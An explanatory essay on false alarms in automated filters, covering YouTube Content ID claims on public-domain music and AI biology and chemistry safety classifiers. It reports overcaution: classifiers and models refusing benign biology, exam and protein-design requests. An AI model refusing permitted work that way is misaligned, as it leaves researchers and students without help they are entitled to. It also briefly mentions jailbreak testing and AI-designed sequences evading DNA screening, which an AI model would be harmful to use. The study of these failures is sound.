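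Exempting all scripture from filters could let through propaganda that quotes it. Fawzi, Ross and Magdy (2026), in *God says we are right!*, searched 124 million tweets from accounts that Twitter had linked to state influence campaigns in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt, Turkey and Iran. The accounts regularly shared verses from the Quran and Hadith (reports of what Muhammad said and did), chosen to suit their state's agenda. One tweet paired a verse asking God to make the country safe with a photograph of the Saudi king kissing the flag.

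The verse is harmless, and a worshipper might post it on the same day, so a classifier given only the verse cannot separate the two uses. Twitter identified the accounts by their behaviour, such as false identities and automated posting. Exempting the quoted verse but still checking the words around it would protect the worshipper without exempting the propagandist's own message.

### How software recognizes music

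A music upload may contain two works with different owners, the composition (the tune and its arrangement) and the recording of a particular performance. A folk band that records an old reel owns its recording, but anyone can still use the tune.

YouTube's Content ID compares uploads with reference files that rights holders supply. It first looks for a known recording (Audio ID) and, if it finds none, for a known melody (Melody ID), according to *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, a preliminary draft by Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026). An upload can still receive both kinds of claim because the database may hold several entries for the same piece.

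To identify a recording, software typically uses a spectral fingerprint:

1. It cuts the sound into short overlapping slices and measures how much energy each slice has at each frequency.
2. It keeps only the strongest peaks, which usually survive background noise and compression.
3. It pairs each peak with a few that follow it, and stores the two frequencies and the time between them as a code.
4. It looks up the codes from a new upload and checks whether the matches line up in time.

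For example, codes at 10.0, 11.3 and 12.1 seconds in the upload may match codes at 70.0, 71.3 and 72.1 seconds in the reference file. The gap is always 60 seconds, which suggests that the upload is an excerpt starting one minute into the recording.

Two pianists never time their notes identically, so a strict comparison can tell their performances apart. But the software also has to recognize a recording that someone has sped up slightly or filmed in a noisy room, so it must tolerate some differences. The more it tolerates, the more likely it is to confuse two performances of the same piece. This is especially likely with classical music, because the score fixes the notes, their order and usually the key, and custom limits the range of speeds.

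Melody matching ignores most of what distinguishes performers. It extracts the sequence of pitches and may store only the steps between them, so a change of key has no effect. The first seven notes of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" give the steps 0, +7, 0, +2, 0, −2 in semitones, whether a child sings them or a brass band plays them. The alphabet song has the same tune and therefore the same steps.

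Melody matching is useful for finding cover versions of a protected song. But if the tune is in the public domain, every recording of it will match every other. These matches are not evidence of wrongdoing, and better software would only find more of them.

### Tune families and stock patterns

Traditional melodies can match even when players think of them as different tunes. Folk song scholars use the term "tune family" for melodies that appear to descend from a common ancestor. As players learn a tune by ear, they change some phrases and keep others. After a few generations, tunes in the same family may have different names but still share half their bars.

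Pieces of traditional music can also resemble each other without descending from the same tune. Many Irish jigs and reels have two eight-bar parts, each played twice, and end their phrases with one of a few common closing figures. Thousands of blues songs use the same twelve-bar sequence of three chords, so a filter that compared only harmony would match nearly all of them with each other.

Surprisal measures how quickly convention weakens a melodic match as evidence of copying. *The Rarity of Musical Audio Signals* (2024) cites a project that generated 68 billion melodies to try to prevent copyright lawsuits. There are about that many ways to fill 12 beats using 8 pitches (8¹² = 2³⁶ ≈ 68.7 billion). If all these melodies were equally common, a 12-note match would carry 36 bits of information, and an accidental match with a given tune would be extremely unlikely.

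Suppose instead that the style leaves a player only two equally plausible choices for each note. The same match then carries 12 bits of information, which means it has a 1 in 4,096 chance of occurring by accident. In a collection of 40,000 independent tunes, a new, independently composed tune would match about ten by accident. Real collections contain families of related tunes, so a tune that matches one member of a family will often match several others.

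### What happens to free recordings on YouTube

To find out how often Content ID wrongly claims music, Arnórsson and colleagues uploaded recordings whose copyright status they knew. In 790 of the videos, the compositions were in the public domain and the recordings had Creative Commons licences that YouTube's rules exclude from Content ID, so any claim on them was a false positive. Many of these recordings came from a museum that gives its recordings away. The researchers also uploaded 4,000 excerpts from commercial recordings, which a perfect system would have claimed. They kept all the videos private and left the screen blank.

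| Uploads | Number | Received a claim | Claims that named the right work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial recordings | 4,000 | 54.7% | 97.9% |
| Free classical recordings | 790 | 45.4% | 92.6% |

Content ID recognized music well but was poor at determining whether anyone had the right to claim it. Treating the first row as recall and the second as the false positive rate gives a J of only 0.09. That figure mixes two genres, so it doesn't measure performance on either. Recall on classical music may be higher, and the false positive rate on new pop songs is probably much lower.

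Content ID also missed many commercial recordings for reasons that have little to do with its matching. It claimed about 90% of major-label recordings of average popularity, compared with 58% of comparable independent ones. The most likely explanation is that many small labels have no reference files in the database because they either lack access or don't find it worth paying an intermediary.

The free classical recordings attracted 417 claims, 295 of them for recordings rather than melodies. Most claims named the right composition, but all named the wrong recording. In one case, Content ID identified a 1960s performance of a Bach suite as a 2010 recording by a different artist. A tolerant fingerprint can be expected to make this error when many performers play from the same score. But the researchers could see only the reference files' labels and couldn't listen to the files. Someone may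 have sold one of the free recordings under another name, in which case the match would be correct but the label wrong.

*Out of Tune?*, an earlier public abstract of the same project by Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, attributes the excessive claims to "copyright trolls". The fuller figures only partly support this. One claimant appeared in 81 of the 417 claims, twice as many as any other, and some of its claims rested on false information about the composer. A piece by Haydn, who died in 1809, was listed as the work of Béla Bartók, who died in 1945. The researchers consider the pattern consistent with deliberate false claims to free works. But more than 80% of the claims didn't name that claimant, and many of these probably came from honest labels whose recordings resemble someone else's.

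The database also handles expired copyrights badly. YouTube does not require rights holders to say when a copyright ends, and the date can differ between countries. Shostakovich's First Symphony is in the public domain in the United States but protected in the European Union until 2045, while his Fifth is protected in both. Arnórsson and colleagues examined claims on 630 compositions that were still protected in the EU. Of the claims on works protected in the United States, 62% applied there, as did 49% of the claims on works in the public domain there. Among works by the same composer, the gap shrank to 6 to 9 percentage points. Rights holders seem to set the territory for a composer's whole catalogue rather than for each piece.

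YouTube says in its transparency report that reference files most often cause trouble when they contain material that the rights holder doesn't exclusively own, such as public-domain works. In the best-known example, which comes from outside music, a news channel submitted a broadcast that included NASA's footage of a Mars rover, and Content ID then made claims against everyone else who used the footage. NASA's own channel was among them, according to Above the Law's *Takedowns over classical composers highlight problems of automated content filtering* (2018).

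YouTube also mentions songs built on a licensed beat. A producer may license the same backing track to many singers, and if one of them submits the finished song as a reference file, Content ID may claim the others' songs. As with a contract template, the copying is deliberate and permitted.

If a label registers the melody of a recorded hymn or traditional reel as its own composition, churches that stream their services and fiddlers who post tunes from a session can also receive claims. Quran recitation has no public-domain tune to register, but its words and much of its pronunciation are fixed, so different reciters can sound very similar. The audit did not include any of these, and its 45% figure applies only to classical music.

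### Claims, disputes and money

YouTube processed 2.5 billion Content ID copyright claims in 2025, according to the company's latest transparency report, summarized in TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*.

| | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Content ID claims | 2,502,941,368 |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 12,840,608 (0.51%) |
| Disputes that uploaders won | 67.42% |
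| Rights holders with access to Content ID | 7,626 |
| Rights holders who used it | 4,454 |

Claims rose by 14% from the year before, while the uploaders' success rate fell slightly from 70%. Uploaders who lost a dispute and then appealed won 75% of the time. At the first stage, uploaders won about 8.7 million disputes, or one for every 290 claims. The share of claims that were wrong could be far higher, since many uploaders never contest a claim.

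An uploader can win a YouTube dispute without anyone ruling on the copyright, because YouTube leaves the first decision to the claimant. The uploader wins if the claimant drops the claim or fails to answer within 30 days. Arnórsson and colleagues cite a small study of 29 successful disputes, in which claimants released 8 claims and let the other 21 lapse. Some of those 21 may have been valid claims that nobody thought worth defending.

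In over 90% of claims, the rights holder chooses to leave the video online and collect the advertising revenue. A church or an amateur fiddler whose channel carries no advertising may lose very little. A professional pianist can lose the income from a performance to a label that had no part in it, though YouTube holds the money during a dispute. EFF, a digital rights group, reports that classical musicians worry about playing even public-domain music. Counts of claims omit the performances that this worry prevents.

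### Checking music made by AI

A music generator can check the recording a user uploads, the lyrics a user types and the finished song. Traditional musicians' work may be wrongly flagged at each stage. If a fiddler uploads a home recording of a reel so that the system can add a guitar part, the upload may match somebody else's recording of the same reel. The finished song may match it too, even if the accompaniment is entirely new.

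Lyrics are easier to check because they are text. Microsoft offers a filter that blocks known lyrics in AI models' output, with the 11-word limit mentioned earlier. The opening line of one of the most widely sung hymns in English, "Amazing grace, how sweet the sound, that saved a wretch like me", has 12 words. John Newton published the hymn in 1779, but hundreds of singers have recorded it since. If the reference collection includes lyrics from any of their albums without marking the words as free to use, the filter will block that line.

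Researchers have proposed many ways to detect copying in the music itself. *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Music Generation* (2020) describes one of the simplest, which finds the longest run of notes in a generated piece that also occurs in the training data. As with counting matching characters in a contract, a long match proves little when the notes are predictable.

*MIDI-GPT* (2025) compares grids in which each row is a time step and each of 128 columns is a pitch. It measures the share of cells that differ. Most cells are empty, so this measure makes all melodies look alike. In a bar with 16 time steps and one note sounding at each, the grid has 2,048 cells, and two melodies that never share a note differ in only 32 of them, or 1.6%. The measure can still find near-identical copies, which is its purpose in *MIDI-GPT*, but only with a very strict threshold. Other recent proposals include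 *SSIMuse* (2025), which adapts an image-similarity measure to written music, and *Towards Assessing Data Replication in Music Generation with Music Similarity Metrics* (2024), which works directly on sound.

These scores mean little until we know how similar human compositions in the same style are, because a score that would be alarming for a string quartet may be ordinary for a reel. The "originality report", by Zongyu Yin, Federico Reuben, Susan Stepney and Tom Collins, supplies this baseline. It compares pieces by human composers with each other to measure normal borrowing within the genre, then compares the generated music with the training data in the same way. The generator is copying too much only if its output is less original than the human pieces.

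*Whole-Song Hierarchical Generation of Symbolic Music Using Cascaded Diffusion Models* (2024) uses a similar comparison. For each two-bar segment *x* of a generated melody, it finds the most similar segment *x′* anywhere in the training set *T*:

S(*x*) = max sim(*x*, *x′*), over all *x′* in *T*.

The researchers calculated the mean of this score for their generator, for human-composed pieces kept out of the training set, and for programs that deliberately copied. The generator's mean was close to that of the human pieces, so on average it copied no more than is usual in the style.

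A few exact copies may barely raise the average score. If ordinary segments score 0.60 and one segment in a hundred is an exact copy scoring 1, the mean rises only to 0.604. A screening system therefore also needs to check the highest scores and measure how often human pieces reach them.

Tune families make it difficult to choose a baseline of human pieces. If the baseline includes variants of tunes in the training set, those variants will score as highly as copies, and a generator that reproduces a single fiddler's version will look normal. Removing all the variants lowers the baseline, so a generator that varies old tunes the way traditional players do will appear to be plagiarizing.

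## Why are routine chemistry and biology requests blocked?

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses two examples to explain why benign and harmful biology are hard to tell apart. To make a live vaccine, a manufacturer has to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash. Out of context, the first steps of either project could look like preparations to hurt someone.

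### What a protocol reveals about its purpose

Most bench work combines a few standard operations. Chemists and biologists purify substances by filtering, spinning, distilling or crystallizing them. They culture cells or microbes by keeping them warm and fed, and they measure the result to check its amount and identity. They choose methods based on physical properties, such as how large a molecule is or what it dissolves in, and not on the product's intended use, so a brewery, a hospital laboratory and a weapons programme all need these operations.

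Protocols also omit their purpose by convention. A protocol gives the steps, their order and the temperatures, while the reason for the work is in the paper's introduction. A researcher who pastes a protocol into a chatbot and asks why the yield is low usually leaves out the introduction. The steps are about equally likely in benign and hazardous work, so their likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1, and seeing them barely changes the probability that the work is hazardous.

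The target of the work (the organism, protein or compound) is more informative, but it is rarely enough to tell whether a request is harmful. Suppose that one biology request in 100,000 comes from someone who means harm, that every such request names a dangerous pathogen, and that only 0.2% of harmless requests do. A harmful request is then 500 times as likely as a harmless one to name a dangerous pathogen, but a filter that blocked every request naming one would still stop about 200 honest users for each attacker. Most people who write about a dangerous pathogen want to detect it, treat it or prevent it from spreading.

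### From a written constitution to a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic builds a hazard classifier. The researchers first write a constitution, a plain-language document that lists which kinds of content to block and which to allow. In Anthropic's example, the classifier should allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

A language model then writes many requests and answers of each kind. The researchers vary these examples by translating, rephrasing and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Finally, they train the request and answer classifiers on the examples. The answer classifier updates its score while the main model is still writing, so it can stop an answer partway through.

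The list of allowed content strongly affects false positives. If it includes household chemistry, the language model produces many harmless examples full of chemical terms, and the classifier learns that the terms alone don't indicate danger. If the list omits the interpretation of blood tests, the classifier classifies questions about them based on the examples they most resemble.

An early prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The improved version cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on a sample of ordinary Claude traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), had a refusal rate of 0.05% on live traffic.

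Both figures are averages over all conversations, most of which have nothing to do with laboratories. If 1% of conversations concerned chemistry or biology and every false alarm occurred in that 1%, an overall rate of 0.38% would mean a rate of 38% in those conversations, and 0.05% would mean 5%. The actual share of false alarms that occurs there is unknown, but it must be considerable because the classifiers screened for chemical and biological hazards.

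### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic says that until June 2026 its classifiers blocked only a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons. For Claude Fable 5, it widened the block to most requests about biology and chemistry. The company said it did this because well-resourced attackers might seek help with risky research outside the narrow selection, and because models had become much better at real scientific tasks.

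Anthropic's evidence for the second reason came from gene therapy. Researchers asked several models to predict how genetic changes would affect the way the outer shell of a virus assembles when that virus is used to carry therapeutic genes into cells. Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, did better than specialized protein models, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. The skill is valuable for making treatments, but Anthropic feared that someone could also use it to design a dangerous virus.

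Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. In Anthropic's apps, flagged requests fell back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it expected many false positives and that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

Fewer than 5% of sessions were affected, but this published figure covers every topic, so it is a poor guide to how often biologists were affected. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that the model-testing company Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. On the Intelligence Index, a mixed set of ten tests run by Artificial Analysis, about 8% of tasks fell back to Opus 4.8, most of them science questions.

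Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, depended heavily on how Vals AI handled flagged questions. The model scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus answered them, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure. The lower score is closer to what developers got when they used the model directly without setting up a fallback.

The gap between the two scores also implies that the classifiers flagged at least 38% of the test, even if Opus would have answered every flagged question correctly. Biology makes up only about a tenth of GPQA Diamond, so most of the flagged questions must have come from other subjects, very probably chemistry. These were exam questions with known answers, not requests for help with an experiment.

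### The August update

The safety margin described earlier for cybersecurity also explains the biology blocks. Anthropic's diagram of the biology classifier divides requests into four bands: clearly benign, very probably benign, dual-use and clearly harmful. The safety margin is the second band, which the classifier blocks as a precaution. At launch, the blocking boundary was so close to the benign end that the classifier caught nearly everything about biology.

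Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe benign uses in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, then retrained the classifier with new examples produced from the revised text. In Anthropic's testing, this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Users should see far fewer interruptions when they ask about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology, and doctors should get more help with clinical work.

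The diagram shows only part of the update, the boundary moving to the right. Anthropic also retrained the classifier, which can change how it ranks requests, so that a question about a blood test no longer scores as high as one about engineering a virus. Raising the threshold on the old classifier alone would have let through more dual-use requests along with the harmless ones. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no recall figure, so we can't calculate J before and after the update.

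We can use the 85% figure to estimate how imprecise the first classifier was. Suppose users sent the same requests before and after the update, and the new classifier blocked 15 of every 100 requests that the old one had blocked. If the new classifier caught everything harmful or dual-use that the old one did, then at most 15 of those 100 requests were harmful or dual-use. The launch version's precision would therefore have been at most 15%, even if blocking dual-use research counts as correct.

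A month later, however, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* stated that the new safeguards fire 85% less often "for benign requests related to elementary biology and medical questions". This is a narrower claim than a drop in all biology fallbacks. If half the original fallbacks concerned research and all of those remained, an 85% drop in the other half would reduce the total by only 42.5%, and the precision estimate above would not hold.

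It is also unclear which of the early blocks Anthropic counts as mistakes. In August, it called the blocked biology questions false positives, though it had blocked them on purpose. The Fable 5.1 system card's definition of a false positive excludes anything the classifier was meant to block, so by that definition many of them would not have been false positives.

### What Fable still hands over

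After the update, Fable 5 still passed dual-use work in virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic said this made Fable unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. With Fable 5.1 in September, queries about life sciences research and development still went to Opus.

Some users may trigger a fallback without typing anything about biology. According to Anthropic, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A student who uploads a folder of papers to format a bibliography could be flagged because of one methods section. After a fallback, the conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back, and the original text may then trigger the filter again.

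A false alarm can also cost money. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for requests that the biology classifier blocks before the model has written anything, but not for similar blocks in cybersecurity. The company says the charge disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that biology is among the categories with the lowest false positive rates, though it doesn't publish the rates.

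Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while organizations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos 5.2. The reported 55% drop in blocks for Fable 5.2 is an overall figure, so it can't be used to tell how much biologists benefited.

Using Opus does not always avoid the problem either. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 and 5.5 have their own filters, which catch a narrower set of requests. Those requests either go to a still less capable model or get no answer.

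### RefusalBench

All these figures describe one company's models, and most come from that company. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models from 13 developers on identical prompts in May 2026, the month before Fable 5 came out.

They wrote 141 prompts in 47 matched triples. All three prompts in a triple ask for the same computational work, such as designing a protein that binds tightly to a target, with the same numbered steps. The targets differ in risk:

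- In the benign version, the target is a human protein with no biosecurity warnings attached.
- In the borderline version, it comes from a pathogen that requires a high-containment laboratory or is on a World Health Organization priority list.
- In the dual-use version, it is a toxin or comes from an organism in the most tightly controlled groups.

Each model received every prompt five times, with a short instruction to act as a helpful research assistant. Three other AI models classified the answers. A strict refusal is an answer that declines or deflects the task. A separate set of 15 openly harmful requests tested whether each model would refuse when it clearly should.

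Strict refusal rates ran from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. The table shows seven of the 19 models.

| Model | Benign refused | Borderline refused | Dual-use refused | J, dual-use | J, openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
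| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Both columns for Youden's J use the refusal rate on benign prompts as the false positive rate. The first counts refusals of dual-use prompts as correct, and the second uses the 15 openly harmful prompts. Kimi K2.6 and Mistral Large 3 both score close to zero because one refuses nearly everything and the other refuses almost nothing.

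Weidener and colleagues prefer the first J because it requires a finer distinction. But the dual-use prompts describe legitimate research, so a model scores higher on this measure by refusing to help a scientist who is developing a treatment for a toxin. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scores only 0.13 because it usually helps such people, though mostly with hedged or incomplete answers. Its J on openly harmful requests is 0.92. The second column is more useful to a reader who thinks most dual-use research deserves help, and the first to one who agrees with Anthropic's policy for Fable. Grok 4.20 has the highest J in both columns.

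The clearest false positive result comes from comparing successive versions of Claude Opus. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically, but version 4.7 usually refused 23 prompts that 4.6 had usually answered, and 21 of these were about ordinary human proteins. The refusal rate on benign prompts rose from 33.3% to 76.6%. Versions 4.6 and 4.7 both refused every dual-use prompt, so recall could not improve, and J (recall minus the benign refusal rate) fell from 0.67 to 0.23.

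The tightening may have made Claude harder to jailbreak, which *RefusalBench* didn't test. Some of the tightening has since been reversed. On Applied Scientific Intelligence's public *RefusalBench* leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.8 refuses 57% of benign prompts and has a J of 0.43. Two of the three AI judges had changed by then, which could explain a small difference, but a drop of 20 percentage points is probably real.

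### Topic, task or form?

*RefusalBench* is a useful test of whether formulaic writing causes false alarms, because its prompts are about as formulaic as scientific requests can be. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33% of the prompts with benign targets, 92% of those with borderline targets and 100% of those with dual-use targets. If the form alone triggered the filters, these rates would be similar. Refusal depended mostly on the target, which suggests that the filters are sensitive to topic.

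The wording isn't perfectly constant, however. Weidener and colleagues checked that the prompts were similar in length across the three risk levels and that no technical keyword appeared at only one level. But the dual-use prompt they print calls its target a toxin and a "select agent", the US term for a pathogen or toxin under special controls. A filter could react to those words without analysing the biology.

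The kind of task also mattered. The four Claude models together refused the following shares of prompts about benign human proteins.

| Task | Benign prompts | Refused by Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a protein's structure | 5 | 10.1% |
| Designing a protocol | 5 | 25.0% |
| Writing analysis scripts | 5 | 27.0% |
| Designing a binder | 9 | 33.9% |
| Designing a new protein | 6 | 39.2% |
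| Designing a sequence | 6 | 48.3% |
| Designing an enzyme | 8 | 83.6% |
| Making a protein more stable | 3 | 100% |

Before the test, Weidener and colleagues ranked the tasks by how directly someone could act on the answer, and the refusal rates broadly followed that ranking. Protocol design was the most procedurally detailed task but had the second-lowest refusal rate, which suggests that numbered steps and laboratory phrasing alone don't provoke refusals. However, each task had only three to nine prompts, so the order of neighbouring rows isn't reliable.

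The filters also treated writing code about a pathogen differently from designing something that acts on it. At the borderline level, the Claude models refused 35% of the scripting prompts and 100% of everything else. GPT-5.5, by contrast, refused 97% of scripting prompts across all levels of risk but 57% of those on structure prediction. Because the two companies' systems differed so much in which forms of request they refused most, form alone does not seem to explain the refusals.

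A direct test of the effect of form would keep the target and task fixed and change only the presentation, for example by requesting the same harmless procedure once as a numbered protocol and once in conversational prose. *RefusalBench* has no such pairs. Its result is compatible with an indirect effect of convention, in which standard steps give a classifier so little information that its decision depends on the target's name.

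### The effect of the provider

Adjusted for task and risk level, the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high through Anthropic's service as through the others. The uncertainty is large because the comparison includes only four Claude models. Accounting for similarity among answers from the same model, the 95% confidence interval is 5.7 to 77.6. Weidener and colleagues detected no effect of the developer's country, but their panel was too small to rule one out.

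The refusals probably come largely from a filter around Claude rather than from the model itself. Of 2,223 Claude refusals, 99.8% gave the same reason, a reference to safety policy. When the researchers repeated part of the test with four different sets of standing instructions, Claude Opus 4.7's overall refusal rate stayed between 94% and 100%, while Amazon Nova Pro's rose from zero to 86.7% under instructions to refuse when in doubt. If Claude itself were making the decision, its refusal rate should also change with the instructions.

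One of the four alternatives stated that the user was a credentialed biomedical researcher doing approved work. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals of benign prompts from 41.7% to 61.7%. Claiming to be legal counsel had similarly backfired with some models in the Swiss court tests.

A refusal can be more disruptive in automated research than in a chat, because a program that uses a language model to run a series of design tools stops altogether if the model refuses one step. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier test of such workflows, ABLE, in which three of six leading models refused every task. They also cite one of the few studies on chemistry, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of questions about controlled substances while Mistral's model attempted all of them.

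*RefusalBench* shows that some systems refuse many harmless requests in computational protein design, while others refuse almost none of the same requests. It covers only that field, so its percentages don't measure error rates for school chemistry, hospital work or laboratory purification.

### SecureBio's and LatchBio's tests

Unlike the Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol seldom blocked safe requests but failed to refuse some high-risk ones. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested the model after its limited release in June 2026 with BioTIER, a set of benign, dual-use and high-risk prompts. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and responded correctly to 99% of the safe ones.

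If the remaining 1% were refusals, the false positive rate was 1% and J was 0.65. Claude Opus 4.6 has a similar J of 0.67 in *RefusalBench*, though the prompts differ, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. Systems with similar J values can make very different errors. A student with a harmless question would much prefer the system that refuses 1% of such questions to the one that refuses a third. A biosecurity official would worry that GPT-5.6 Sol answered a third of the high-risk prompts, when the best systems on BioTIER refuse more than 90%.

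SecureBio's summary doesn't give a rate for the dual-use prompts, which are the hardest to judge, but its run of ABLE offers some indirect evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than any other model on every task it attempted, but it refused the highest-level planning steps. OpenAI had switched off its external biology filters for that part of the assessment, so these refusals came from the model itself.

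The company LatchBio built a test called BiosecBench-Refusal from deliberately misleading tasks. Some are dangerous but disguised as routine work, and others are routine research that sounds dangerous because it involves viruses, toxins or bacteria. xAI's Grok 4.6 was the only model that refused more than half of the disguised tasks and also answered more than half of the routine ones.

A model that refused half of all tasks at random would score 50% on each count, so LatchBio's claim of "above 50%" means only that Grok 4.6 did better than chance. Without the exact rates, we can't tell by how much. The result still suggests that the test is difficult, because every other model scored 50% or below on at least one count.

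LatchBio reports that Grok 4.6 declined one task because the benign cover story didn't fit an attached file. It helped neutralize toxins but not redesign them. Its decisions seem to have depended on what the work would produce, whereas a cruder filter would have blocked any request containing the word "toxin". Nearly all its refusals came from the model's own reasoning rather than a separate classifier, and LatchBio found no mistaken refusals in its other biology tests.

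This is encouraging for the classifiers' makers because it suggests that a capable reader can often tell a harmless request from a harmful one. That ability doesn't help when a text omits its purpose, as many protocols do.

### DNA synthesis screening

Biology also has a similarity-based filter, which is older than chatbots. Many companies that make custom DNA for researchers compare each order with a database of sequences of concern, such as genes from regulated pathogens and toxins. If an order matches, an employee usually examines it and may ask the customer what it is for.

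Related species inherited their genes from common ancestors, and genes for basic tasks, such as copying DNA or building proteins, have changed very little because most changes would kill the organism. A harmless soil bacterium can therefore share long stretches of such a gene with a dangerous relative, much as contracts share wording by convention. DNA has four letters, so if sequences were random, each letter would carry 2 bits of information and a match of 50 letters would carry 100 bits, which would make an accidental match practically impossible.

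Suppose two versions of a gene differ at random positions, and a filter searches for exact matches of n letters. If a fraction p of the letters match, the chance that a given n-letter stretch is identical in both versions is pⁿ.

| Letters the two versions share | Chance that 50 letters match | Chance that 200 letters match |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 13% |
| 95% | 8% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 0.5% | Almost zero |

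For closely related species, even a match of 200 letters is weak evidence that the ordered DNA comes from the dangerous one. A whole gene contains many such stretches, so the chance of at least one match is higher than the table suggests. Checking shorter stretches makes it harder to slip a dangerous gene past the filter in pieces, but also produces more false alarms. US government guidance from 2010 recommended checking stretches of 200 letters, and the 2023 revision called for a move to 50.

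The 2010 guidance also included a remedy for conserved genes, called the best-match approach. The software compares the order with a large general database as well as the list of concern, and flags it only if the closest match belongs to a listed organism. If a harmless species has a sequence just as close, the match can't show which of the two the customer has in mind. The approach works only if someone has sequenced the harmless relative and added it to the database. A reference model corrects for memorized code in the same way.

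As with the GPL, a filter can correctly identify the source of the material and still raise a false alarm. A gene for basic metabolism from a plague bacterium comes from a dangerous organism, but it can't cause plague by itself.

Recent tests of DNA screening have focused on the hazardous sequences it misses. Weidener and colleagues cite research in which AI-designed variants of hazardous proteins reliably evaded existing screening. SecureBio found that a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards could usually get past one commercial screening algorithm, though by a known method that would be inconvenient in practice. These results don't measure how often screening wrongly flags ordinary orders. But they create pressure to flag looser matches to known hazards, which would catch more harmless related sequences unless the software also got better at recognizing what a sequence does.

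Language models filter requests at the design stage, and DNA screening checks sequences when they are ordered. Screening may therefore still stop an order for a dangerous sequence that a model wrongly helped to design. It cannot correct a model's refusal to help with a harmless sequence, because the project ends before there is anything to screen.

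## How far can published error rates be trusted?

Companies and researchers count false alarms in different ways. Anthropic gave the share of sessions in which Fable 5's safeguards triggered, while GitHub reported the share of Copilot's alarms that were recitations. To compare these figures, we need to know how many requests a session contains and how many of them are harmful, and companies rarely publish either number.

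### Requests, sessions and alarms

In a hypothetical month, a chatbot answers a million requests, nearly all harmless, in 50,000 sessions of 20 requests each. Its filter raises 2,000 alarms, 1,500 of them false.

| Counted per | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 1,500 / 1,000,000 | 0.15% |
| Session | 1,500 / 50,000 | 3% |
| Alarm | 1,500 / 2,000 | 75% |

The session rate is correct only if no session contains more than one false alarm. If blocked users rephrase their questions and set off the filter three times each, the 1,500 false alarms fall in 500 sessions and the rate is 1%.

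Longer sessions are more likely to include a false alarm. If each request has an independent 0.15% chance of a false alarm, a chat of 20 requests has a 3% chance of at least one, while a programming agent that sends 400 requests has a 45% chance. The agent's user will therefore think much less of the filter than the chat user does, though its accuracy per request is the same for both.

The share of alarms that are false is 1 minus precision, so it also depends on the base rate of attacks. With twice as many attackers, that share would fall from 75% to 60%, although the filter would still block 1,500 legitimate requests.

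### What an average hides

For someone who works in a formulaic genre, the relevant rate is the share of harmless requests in that genre that the filter flags. Published figures usually average over everything. Suppose a filter flags 40% of the harmless requests in a genre that makes up 2% of traffic, and 0.2% of the rest. The overall rate is

0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 0.2% ≈ 1%.

The genre accounts for 80% of the false positives, and people who work in it trigger the filter 200 times as often as everyone else.

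An overall false positive rate sets an upper limit on the rate for any one genre. If the overall rate is *F* and the genre makes up a share *s* of harmless traffic, the genre's rate cannot exceed *F*/*s*. With an overall rate of 1% and a share of 2%, the filter could still be flagging half of the genre's harmless texts. If the share is no larger than the overall rate, the filter could be flagging all of them.

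The average can also improve without any change to the filter. If ordinary traffic in the example doubles, the genre's share drops to about 1% and the overall rate to 0.6%. An operator could truthfully report 40% fewer false alarms per request, but the filter would still flag 40% of the genre.

### Benchmarks built to provoke refusals

Researchers who study over-refusal usually write harmless prompts that look dangerous and count how many a model refuses. XSTest, a set of 250 handwritten prompts published in 2024, pioneered this method, according to *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Its prompts use words with double meanings, figurative language and harmless contexts.

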